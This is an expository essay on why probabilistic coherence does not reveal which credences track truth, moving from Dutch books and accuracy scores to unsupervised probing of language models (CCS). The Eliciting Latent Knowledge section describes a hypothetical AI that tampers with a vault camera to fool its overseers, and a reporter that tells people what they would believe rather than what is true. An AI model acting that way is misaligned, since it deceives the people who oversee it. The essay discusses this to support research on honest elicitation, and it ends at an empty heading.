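# Why probabilistic coherence does not determine which credence function tracks truth

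## Credence, coherence and truth-tracking

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers and statisticians usually call a person's credences coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Checking this requires only the credences themselves. For example, 60% confidence in rain and 60% confidence in no rain are incoherent whatever the weather, because the two must sum to 100%. Finding out which of the two credences is closer to the truth requires checking the weather. It is not obvious how much an observer can learn about the truth of a set of beliefs from knowing only that they are coherent.

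This old question in epistemology now has practical importance for research on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next). Some researchers hope to identify what a model treats as true using only the consistency of its internal representations.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

A *proposition* is anything that can be true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". A *world* is a logically consistent assignment of true or false to every proposition under discussion. If rain and wind are the only basic propositions, there are four worlds (both, neither, rain only, wind only), and exactly one is actual. A *credence function* c assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1, and c(A) is the number it assigns to A.

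The probability axioms are three conditions on such a function. For a finite set of propositions that contains "not A" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B, they are:

1. Non-negativity: c(A) is never below 0.
2. Normalisation: if A is true in every world, c(A) = 1.
3. Finite additivity: if A and B are true together in no world, c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B).

"Rain or no rain" is true in every world, and its two halves are never true together, so the second and third axioms together imply that c(rain) + c(no rain) = 1. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 break this rule, and a bookmaker can profit from an agent who holds them. The buyer of a bet pays a price at the start and receives a stake if the proposition is true, or nothing if it is false. The bet is fair by the buyer's credences when the price equals the stake times the credence in the proposition, because expected gain and expected loss then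 cancel. For an agent with credence 0.6 in each proposition, $0.60 is therefore a fair price both for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and for a bet that pays $1 if it does not, and the bookmaker sells the agent both bets at that price.

| World | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| It does not rain | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |

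The agent has paid $1.20 for two bets that together return exactly $1 whatever the weather. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose the agent money in every world. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 also loses money, because the bookmaker can buy both bets from the agent for $0.80 and collect $1.

In *Coherence*, Skyrms gives a case with three propositions in which the bookmaker loses. The bookmaker puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, one ounce on the same contract for Molly, and four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer buys the two separate contracts for two ounces and sells back the combined one for four. Whichever horse wins, the payouts cancel, and the customer keeps two ounces.

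According to the *Dutch book theorem*, if a credence function violates any of the probability axioms, some set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how to construct the bets for each violation. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the possibility of such a loss only in passing, in his essay "Truth and Probability". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently and identified degrees of belief with betting prices. In 1937 he gave the name *coherent* to degrees of belief that are not open to a Dutch book.

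John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955: against credences that obey the axioms, no finite set of fair bets loses in every world. The rain example is small enough to check by hand. Let the agent's credence be p in rain and 1 − p in no rain, and let the agent buy a bet with stake x on rain and one with stake y on no rain (a negative stake means that the agent sells the bet). The agent's net gain is

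- (1 − p)(x − y) if it rains,
- −p(x − y) if it does not.

No choice of stakes makes the agent lose in both worlds, because x − y would have to be both negative and positive.

This calculation does not depend on whether it rains. An agent who gives rain a credence of 0.1 on the morning of a downpour is as safe from a Dutch book as one who gives it 0.9, and every value in between is also coherent.

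A bookmaker who has already seen the rain can take money from a coherent agent with credence 0.6 in rain by buying the bet on rain for 60 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the converse theorem is false if "sure loss" includes this case. The theorem holds if a sure loss means a loss in every world, regardless of what anyone knows about the actual one. The bookmaker has outside information that a particular proposition is true or false. Such information is called a *label*, after the machine learning practice of attaching correct answers to examples.

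Philosophers dispute whether the threat of a Dutch book gives anyone a reason to be coherent. An incoherent agent can decline to bet, and a generous bookmaker could arrange the bets in the agent's favour. Skyrms, following Ramsey, treats the cunning bettor as a dramatic device for exposing a deeper inconsistency, in which the agent puts two different prices on the same arrangement. This dispute doesn't affect whether coherence determines which credence function tracks truth, because that question assumes the agent is already coherent.

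### What it takes to track the truth

A credence function is *truth-tracking* if it assigns higher credence to truths than to falsehoods over a range of questions, and would have differed had the truth differed. We can check the first condition by comparing the credences with the correct answers, but the second concerns what would have happened in other circumstances.

The notion of truth-tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain what turns a true belief into knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from work of 1981, Nozick (1988) proposes two conditions: the person would not believe the proposition if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Nozick wrote about outright belief in single propositions. Applied to credences, the same idea is that confidence should rise and fall with the facts.

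Nozick's conditions concern only the situations that would or might arise if the proposition were false (or true), which are those close to the actual one. Someone who sees a barn in ordinary countryside can track the fact that it is a barn, even though a papier-mâché imitation is logically possible. If the surrounding fields are full of such imitations, the same belief, based on the same visual evidence, no longer tracks the fact. A Dutch book, by contrast, must lose money in every possible world, however remote, so whether a set of bets is a Dutch book does not depend on which world is actual.

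If world w were actual, an agent would have some credence function c_w. The coherence of c_w depends only on c_w itself, whereas tracking truth depends on how c_w changes with w. An agent who would have the same credences in every world can therefore be coherent without tracking any truths.

Suppose a traveller gets all her beliefs about trains from last year's timetable. The timetable never puts a train in two places at once, its connections fit, and her credences obey every axiom of probability. If the railway has since changed the times, many of her beliefs are false, and they would have been the same whatever new times the railway had chosen.

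Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a milder case with real people. They gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The consistency rule was that post A cannot be more likely than post B to be the man's while B is more likely than A. The annotators' answers were perfectly consistent, but they were correct only 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples, where random guessing would have scored about 50%. This rule is a small part of coherence, so the result should not carry much weight, but it illustrates how easily people can pass a consistency check.

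A credence function can be coherent and completely confident without tracking truth. A credence is confident when it is far from 0.5, but it can be far from 0.5 on the wrong side. For any possible world, the function that assigns credence 1 to everything true in that world and 0 to everything false in it satisfies all three probability axioms, whether or not that world is the actual one.

A belief can also be true by luck. Nozick discusses an example of the kind the philosopher Edward Gettier made famous. A man has good evidence that a particular one of the two people in his office owns a Ford, and concludes that someone in the office does. That person has no Ford, but the other, a stranger to him, happens to own one, which makes his conclusion true. He would still have believed it if the stranger had owned no car, so his belief does not track the truth.

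In a less obvious example, operators stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank so that he believes he is floating in a tank. The belief is true and partly caused by his being in the tank, and he would not have it if he were elsewhere. It still fails Nozick's second condition, because the operators could as easily have given him the opposite belief while he was in the tank. A causal link between a fact and a belief is not always enough for tracking.

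Judging credences "over a range of questions" gives some protection against luck. A coin flip answers one yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but gets ten in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts. A long run of correct answers is still only evidence of tracking, because it doesn't settle what the credences would have been if the facts had been different.

### Why look for truth without labels

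When labels are plentiful, we can find a truth-tracking credence function by comparing the candidates with the correct answers. This method doesn't work for propositions that nobody has labels for, and a learned model may well represent facts of that sort.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The system chooses its actions with the help of a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge the predicted footage. Some complicated sequence of actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage accurately, the model has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, but the people see only a diamond on its pedestal.

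A natural remedy is to train a second component, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions about the vault, using labels from easy cases in which people are sure what happened. But two different reporters do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" puts what the model represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. As long as people make no mistakes in the easy cases, the two give identical answers to every labelled question. They disagree when the footage deceives people, which is when the answer matters most.

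Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that a training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour cannot guarantee a system that honestly reports its beliefs, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a strategy may still succeed if learning happens to favour the honest reporter. The theorem also does not rule out strategies that examine the inside of the system.

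A fact that has no label now may get one later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle supplied the missing label when he saw the planet through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. For many questions that people would like to ask an AI system, no comparable observation is expected.

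This problem already arises in a more ordinary form with language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat human errors, and one that learns to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. The blog-post experiment suggests that such a model can also contain information that its human labellers could not have given it. An algorithm by Wen and colleagues that used no labels identified the bloggers' gender with about 80% accuracy, the same as with the correct labels and well above the annotators' 60%. They could measure this only because the bloggers had stated their gender, and accuracy cannot be measured on a question whose answer nobody knows.

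Without labels, a researcher would have to recognise a model's beliefs by their structure. The researcher would search the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A *feature* is a property of inputs that can be read from these numbers, such as sentiment, a speaker's opinion or the presence of a word. A *probe* is a small classifier that computes a value for a sentence from the activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and maps it to a number between 0 and 1. A probe's values for a set of sentences can serve as a candidate credence function.

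Researchers test a candidate credence function for consistency with *contrast pairs*, which complete the same question once with "yes" and once with "no". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a pair. The two halves express a proposition and its negation, so coherent values for them must sum to one.

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to show this kind of consistency, and they based Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for training probes without labels, on that expectation. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested CCS and a range of other methods on data they had made harder, for instance by adding features that stand out more strongly than truth. None of the methods performed reliably well.

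## Why coherence cannot tell one possible world from another

Almost any set of propositions has infinitely many coherent credence functions, and the probability axioms do not identify which possible world is actual. Better methods and cleaner data cannot remove this limit on searching for truth by consistency alone.

### Coherent credences are averages of worlds

Each possible world has a function that assigns 1 to every proposition true in that world and 0 to every false one. De Finetti showed that a credence function is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of these functions, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a short proof.

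A coherent function c gives some credence w_i to the complete description of each world i, such as "rain and no wind". Exactly one of these descriptions must be true, so the axioms make the numbers w_i non-negative and make them sum to 1. Any proposition A is equivalent to the claim that the actual world is one of those in which A is true. By additivity, c(A) is therefore the sum of w_i over those worlds, which is the average of A's truth values (1 or 0) across all worlds, weighted by w_i. Conversely, the truth values at each world obey the three axioms, and averaging preserves all three, so any weighted average of them is coherent.

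Rain and wind are logically independent, meaning that every combination of truth values is possible. One possible choice of weights for their four worlds gives these credences:

| World | Weight | Rain | Wind | Rain or wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain only | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wind only | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence (weighted average) | | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

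An agent can choose any three of the weights, as long as they sum to at most 1, and the fourth must then bring the total to 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would be just as coherent. Even an agent who has settled on 0.3 for rain and 0.4 for wind can give "rain and wind" any credence from 0 to 0.3.

With n independent propositions there are 2^n worlds and 2^n − 1 free numbers. Ten propositions leave 1,023 free numbers, and twenty leave more than a million.

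We can picture the coherent credence functions as a shape with the possible worlds at its corners. Two worlds give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, study the general shape. The actual world is one of the corners, and the shape is the same whichever corner it is.

Logical links between propositions remove the corners that would violate them. Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* gives the example of three friends in 2018 discussing NASA's plan to launch a rover to Mars in 2020. The rover can land only if it launches, so no possible world has a landing without a launch, and three of the four corners remain.

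- The pessimist gives 40% to a launch and 30% to a successful landing. Her weights are 0.3 for a launch with a landing, 0.1 for a launch alone and 0.6 for no launch.
- The optimist gives 90% to a launch and 60% to a landing, so her weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
- The muddled friend gives 40% to a launch and 60% to a landing. No weights produce these credences, because he is more confident of the landing than of the launch it requires.

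The link between landing and launching shows that the muddled friend made a mistake, but not whether the pessimist or the optimist is right, because those two disagree about Congress and engineering.

If the logical links among the propositions allow m possible worlds, a coherent credence function has m − 1 free values. Coherence therefore fixes every credence only when m = 1, and in that case logic alone determines whether each proposition is true.

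### The symmetry argument

Although many functions are coherent, one of them might still stand out in some way that depends on coherence alone. The following argument shows that only one function can, and that it is useless for finding the truth. It has three premises:

1. Permuting the worlds (redistributing the same weights among them in any order) turns every coherent function into a coherent function.
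2. A rule that uses coherence alone depends only on which functions are coherent. Permuting the worlds leaves that set unchanged, so it must also leave the rule's choice unchanged.
3. The rule picks exactly one function.

Suppose the rule picks a function with weight 0.2 on "rain only" and 0.4 on "neither". Swapping these two weights produces a different function, which contradicts the premise that the choice stays the same. So the two weights must be equal. The same reasoning applies to every pair of worlds, and the rule must therefore pick the *uniform* function, which gives each of N worlds weight 1/N.

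Each of n independent propositions is true in exactly half of the worlds, so the uniform function, which gives every world equal credence, gives each proposition a credence of 1/2 whether it is true or false. Compound propositions can receive other values. "Rain or wind", for instance, gets 3/4, even on a dry, still day. The uniform function does not track truth, because its values are the same whichever world is actual.

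Permuting the weights preserves coherence under de Finetti's characterisation, because reordering them cannot make any of them negative or change their sum. For example, if someone is 90% confident of rain, exchanging the weights of "rain only" and "neither" gives a coherent function that assigns 90% to "both rain and wind, or neither". Most people would find the original belief more natural, but appealing to naturalness adds a standard beyond coherence.

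This premise also holds for an infinite list of worlds, but in that case a rule that uses coherence alone cannot pick any credence function, because no coherent function stays the same under every permutation. Suppose the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a function would have to give the even-numbered worlds a total of 1/2, because a permutation can exchange them with the odd-numbered ones. By similar reasoning, it would have to give the multiples of three a total of 1/3. But a permutation can also carry the even numbers onto the multiples of three, so the two totals would have to be equal, which is impossible.

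Most real procedures violate the premise that the rule uses only coherence. The starting point of a computer search, or the order in which a person lists propositions, can break the tie. But a computer that picks a coherent function at random, with equal chances for functions that differ only by a permutation, is as likely to pick one that is 95% confident of rain as one that is 95% confident of no rain. A tie-breaker can reliably favour truths only if something besides coherence connects it to the facts.

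A rule could also return a set of functions instead of exactly one, but the set would have to contain every permutation of each of its members. For example, a researcher might ask for functions that are coherent and completely certain about everything. This narrows an infinite set to one function per world, and only one of those functions matches the actual world. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a coherent forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

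The argument also takes the list of worlds as given. Mahtani shows in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* that philosophers can draw up this list in several ways, and the choice affects which truths coherence requires a person to be certain of. On one common view of possibility, George Orwell is Eric Blair in every world where he exists, because the two names belong to one man. Coherence would then require even a reader who has never heard that Orwell was a pen name to be certain that Orwell is Blair.

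Another option is to list only the worlds in which the agent has the credences she actually has. A bookmaker can then exploit any agent who is unsure what her own credences are. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5, but she is only 90% sure that it is. She sells the bookmaker, for 90 cents, a bet that pays $1 if her credence in rain is 0.5, and she loses 10 cents in every listed world. On this reading, coherence does require true beliefs about one contingent matter, her own credences. But the list still contains both rainy and dry worlds, and removing the dry ones would require a label showing that it actually rains.

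### Scoring credences for accuracy

Dutch book arguments for coherence concern money. Some philosophers, including James Joyce in 1998, have argued for coherence from accuracy instead. A common measure of inaccuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value (1 or 0), summed or averaged over propositions.

Predd and colleagues proved a theorem that connects accuracy with coherence. For every incoherent function, some coherent function scores better in every world. For a coherent function, no rival scores at least as well in every world. The muddled friend's credences about the rover illustrate the first half. If he changed both of them to 0.5, his summed Brier score would improve whatever happened:

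| World | 0.4 for launch, 0.6 for landing | 0.5 for each |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and landing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Launch only | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| No launch | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The summed Brier score is the squared distance from a credence function to the corner that represents the actual world. An incoherent function lies outside the solid of coherent functions, and moving it to the nearest point of the solid brings it closer to every corner. Moving a coherent function closer to one corner takes it farther from at least one other. So if two people have different coherent functions, each is more accurate than the other in some possible world. We cannot tell who is more accurate without knowing something about which world is actual.

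Predd and colleagues prove the theorem for the Brier score and every other continuous score that is *proper*, meaning that a person gets the best expected score only by announcing her real credence. They assume that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each proposition. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) proves the part of the theorem about incoherent functions under weaker conditions.

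Expected accuracy doesn't settle disagreements between coherent people either. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.3. If it rains, Ann's Brier score for that proposition is 0.04 and Ben's is 0.49. If it stays dry, hers is 0.64 and his is 0.09. Ann expects her own score to be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The other expectations follow in the same way:

| | Expected score of Ann's 0.8 | Expected score of Ben's 0.3 |
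|---|---|---|
| By Ann's probabilities | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| By Ben's probabilities | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Each expects to do better than the other by 0.25. In general, someone with credence p expects a credence of q to score p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest when q = p. Every coherent person who uses a proper score expects her own credences to score at least as well as any others, however far they are from the truth.

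If a score is not proper, a coherent person can expect some other credence to do better than her own. When the score is the absolute difference between credence and truth value, for example, Ann expects a score of 0.32 if she announces her credence of 0.8 but only 0.20 if she announces 1. Ben expects his best score from announcing 0. If both announced what they expect to score best, one of them would be completely wrong.

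Requiring people to be coherent with each other would not settle which credences track the truth. Easwaran and Stern discuss an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a husband gives rain a 25% chance and his wife gives it 50%. A bookmaker makes a bet with each of them at odds that person considers fair, and takes $1 from the couple whether or not it rains. The couple could prevent this by agreeing on 25%, but agreeing on 50% or 99% would also prevent it.

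### Updating on evidence

The standard rule for revising credences in response to new evidence is *conditionalisation*. An agent who learns that E is true sets the weight of every world in which E is false to 0, then multiplies the other weights by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The remaining worlds therefore keep their relative weights.

If the pessimist and the optimist both learn that the rover has launched, the pessimist's credence in a successful landing becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the optimist's becomes 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The pessimist is now more confident than the optimist because most of her doubt was about the launch. Both have updated correctly and are still coherent, but they disagree because their *priors* (their credences before the evidence) were different.

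This freedom in the prior remains after an agent learns evidence E, for the worlds where E is true. If E is false in at least one world, any coherent function that is certain of E can be reached from a prior that halves the function's weights and puts the other half of the total on worlds where E is false. Conditionalising on E then restores the original weights. Learning E therefore rules out the worlds where E is false, but does not restrict how an agent divides her credence among the others.

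The uniform prior does not solve this problem, because an agent who starts from it learns nothing about one independent proposition from observing the others. Agents with different priors can reach similar credences after a long run of shared evidence, but only if their priors meet further conditions.

### The gain from repairing incoherence

Coherence guarantees a small improvement in accuracy. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a summed Brier score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she changes both credences to 0.5, which she can do without any evidence about the weather, her score falls to 0.50 in both worlds.

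Hess and Levine, drawing on the theorem of Predd and colleagues, state that moving to the nearest coherent function improves the score in every world by at least the distance moved. For the Brier score, this is the squared distance, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The muddled friend's score improved by 0.02 in two worlds, but by 0.22 in the world with a launch but no landing.

This gain is usually small compared with the benefit of being right. Suppose another agent has credence 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. The nearest coherent credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Adopting them lowers her score from 0.10 to 0.08 if it rains, and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it doesn't. Her score improves by 0.02 in either case, but it differs by 1.20 between a rainy and a dry day.

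Making a set of forecasts coherent can also make an individual forecast worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts are incoherent, and the nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, this change would make the first forecast five points too high when it had been exactly right. The total squared error would still fall, because the second forecast's error would shrink by more than the first's would grow. An observer who sees only the inconsistent numbers cannot know which one to trust.

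### Consistency and accuracy in language model forecasts

Consistency can still go together with accuracy in practice, perhaps because capable forecasters are better at both. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it does, using forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper measures how badly the forecasters' probabilities for groups of logically related questions break ten rules of probability, then compares this inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known.

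The table gives some of the correlations they found, using a measure of inconsistency based on the profit a trader could guarantee. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: c(A) × c(B given A) = c(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation: c(A) + c(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
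| Limits on c(A or B), given c(A) and c(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Overall, the more consistent forecasters were more accurate. But on the news questions, forecasters that followed the negation rule more closely, a rule researchers also use on contrast pairs, tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. They also note that a forecaster can pass several of the checks, including negation, by answering 50% to everything.

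Such a correlation does not show whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues therefore repaired the forecasts of GPT-4o mini by adjusting its answers to related questions until they agreed. Four rounds of repair for the negation rule reduced the average violation from 0.036 to 0.004 but worsened the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.201. Repairs for other rules improved the score slightly. Across all the versions, the score ranged from 0.171 to 0.204, with no reliable gain.

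These results are consistent with the theorem about repair, which guarantees a better total score for a whole group of related questions. Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question in each group. If a model answers negated questions less accurately than the originals, combining the two answers can make the answer to the original question worse.

More recent studies also find that consistency and accuracy go together. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's returns on various stocks and calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee against each model's answers. The models' ranking by coherence closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100 between models, while the Brier scores varied by only about 10%.

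In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) looked for the same relationship within individual models, using problems with known correct probabilities. He asked seven models for the probability of a claim, and separately for the numbers needed to calculate it, such as the probability that a news source is careful. In every model, errors tended to be larger when the direct and calculated answers were further apart (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). Potash notes that part of this relationship is automatic, because when two answers to the same question disagree, at least one must be wrong.

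Agreement provides no such guarantee, since both answers can be wrong in the same way. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on the logarithmic scale that Potash used, but their average errors were 0.41 and 0.73. The most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average gap of only 0.08 and an average error of 0.34. (Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 on this scale is about 2.5 percentage points.)

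Yuan and colleagues returned to the question of whether repair helps. They began with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and compared several ways of improving them:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities must sum to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.79% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without training | +3.98% | −100% |
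| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.57% | −41.54% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts | −9.32% | −86.12% |

Of the two methods that removed every violation, one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Both were less accurate than averaging, which left more than half of the inconsistency in place. The most accurate method used additional information, because Yuan and colleagues trained its model on questions with known outcomes and gave it the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.32% to 2.67%, about the same as from moving to the nearest consistent forecasts without any training.

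## Credence functions built on arbitrary features

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for training probes without labels, checks one consequence of the probability axioms, that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to one. Any rule for answering yes-or-no questions, even tossing a coin for each, gives a credence function that passes this check perfectly if it assigns one to the chosen answer and zero to the other. The other axioms exclude many such functions, but for every possible world they allow at least one that assigns one to every proposition true in that world.

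### The CCS loss

Training a probe means adjusting its weights to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible. Burns and colleagues calculate the loss from contrast pairs. Let p(yes) be the probe's value for a question completed with "yes", and p(no) its value for the same question completed with "no". The loss for that question is the sum of two terms:

- The consistency term is [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]², which is zero when the two values sum to one.
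- The confidence term is min{p(yes), p(no)}², the square of the smaller value, which is zero when at least one value is zero.

The total loss is the average over all questions. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss for this question is 0.05. To get the probe's answer, Burns and colleagues average p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 here, and count anything above 0.5 as "yes".

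The consistency and confidence terms are both needed. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every sentence is perfectly consistent but doesn't classify any sentence as true or false. A probe that outputs 0 for every sentence has a confidence term of zero but classifies both sentences in every pair as false.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the confidence term also pushes the probe toward extreme outputs, however unsure the language model is. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, which it can reduce to 0.0001 by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead. At best, the trained probe can therefore indicate which sentences the model treats as true, but not how confident the model is in them. A proper score would avoid this problem, but calculating one requires the correct answers.

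The CCS loss does not include the correct answers, so the case for the method rests on the expectation that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Burns and colleagues knew of one exception, which is whether a sentence ends in "yes" or "no". A probe that outputs 1 for "yes" sentences and 0 for "no" sentences has zero loss, and it answers "yes" to every question. To remove this solution, they subtract the average activations of the "yes" sentences from the activations of each "yes" sentence, and do the same for the "no" sentences, so that the two groups have the same average.

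### Searching for a concept by its relations

In 2023 Hänni and several collaborators described CCS as one case of a general method: list the relations that a concept satisfies, then search a model for whatever features satisfy them. The method resembles *Ramsification*, a philosophical technique named after the same Frank Ramsey who mentioned the possibility of a Dutch book. Ramsification gives meaning to the new terms of a theory by using the theory itself. Hänni's example is a small theory with the undefined terms "electron" and "charge":

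- Electrons have charge.
- Things with charge tickle you.
- Electrons cause lightning.

Ramsification assigns the two terms whatever meanings make these sentences as close to true as possible. In CCS, the only undefined term is "true", and the theory has two sentences: that a proposition and its negation have opposite truth values, and that one of them is close to fully true.

Hänni worried that some convoluted meanings would probably always satisfy such a theory very well without being the intended concepts. For example, if "has charge" means "tickles you", and "electron" means "anything that both tickles you and causes lightning", all three sentences of the electron theory are true by definition but contain no physics. Hänni suggested searching only among features that a machine has learned because they are useful for some task, hoping that many of these are reasonable concepts.

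The same difficulty appears in Hänni's proposal to find a model's preferences. A researcher could look for a feature whose ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of rational choice, but ranking lotteries by the expected value of any quantity, such as rainfall, also satisfies those axioms.

Hänni also compares CCS to the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a proposition is true if it belongs to a suitable coherent system of propositions. Adding labelled examples, such as "2 + 2 = 4", would bring in the rival correspondence theory, which holds that a proposition is true if it matches the facts. A standard objection to the coherence theory is that many incompatible systems are coherent, and the corresponding claim about CCS is a theorem.

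### Answering by coin flip

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that for any way of assigning 0 or 1 to questions, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and gives exactly those answers. Suppose we toss a coin for each of three questions and build a probe that answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails:

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p(yes) | p(no) | Loss |
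|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe gets one answer out of three right, yet its loss is zero. To prove the general case, let h be the assigned number (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h.

1. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
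2. The confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}², which is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0.
3. The average that determines the answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

Since the loss is a sum of squares, it cannot be negative. Three coins can land in eight ways, and each gives a probe with zero loss. One of these eight probes is correct on every question, and another is wrong on every question. For n questions, there are 2^n probes with zero loss.

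This first theorem concerns probes that are certain of everything. The second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues covers probes with intermediate values. Given any probe and any pattern of yes-or-no answers, they construct another probe that has the same loss as the original and gives the chosen answers. Wherever the original probe already gives the chosen answer to a question, the new probe keeps both of its values. Wherever it does not, the new probe replaces each value v with 1 − v. (This requires that the original probe's average is never exactly 0.5, because reversing the values would then change nothing.)

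For example, suppose a researcher trains a probe that has a loss of 0.02 and answers 90% of questions correctly. Then there is also a probe with the same loss that answers every question wrongly, and another whose answers follow the coin. The researcher therefore cannot conclude from the low loss that the trained probe tracks the truth.

Reversing a pair of values leaves the consistency term unchanged. If the two values sum to s, the reversed values sum to 2 − s, which is just as far from one. But reversal can change the original confidence term, which is small only if one of the values is near 0 and gives no credit for values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrised version, in which the confidence term is the squared distance from 0 or 1 of whichever value is closest to either:

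min{p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes), 1 − p(no)}²

The pair from the cat example shows why the theorem needs this change:

| p(yes), p(no) | Consistency term | Original confidence term | Original loss | Symmetrised confidence term | Symmetrised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1, 0.8 (reversed) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The reversed pair scores better under the original loss, even though it implies that cats are not mammals, because that loss favours low values. A probe forced to output the same number for every sentence does best with 0.4. Under the symmetrised loss, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good. Symmetrising matters only for pairs that do not sum to one, because reversing a pair such as 0.9 and 0.1 exchanges the two values and leaves the original loss unchanged.

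### What a real probe can express

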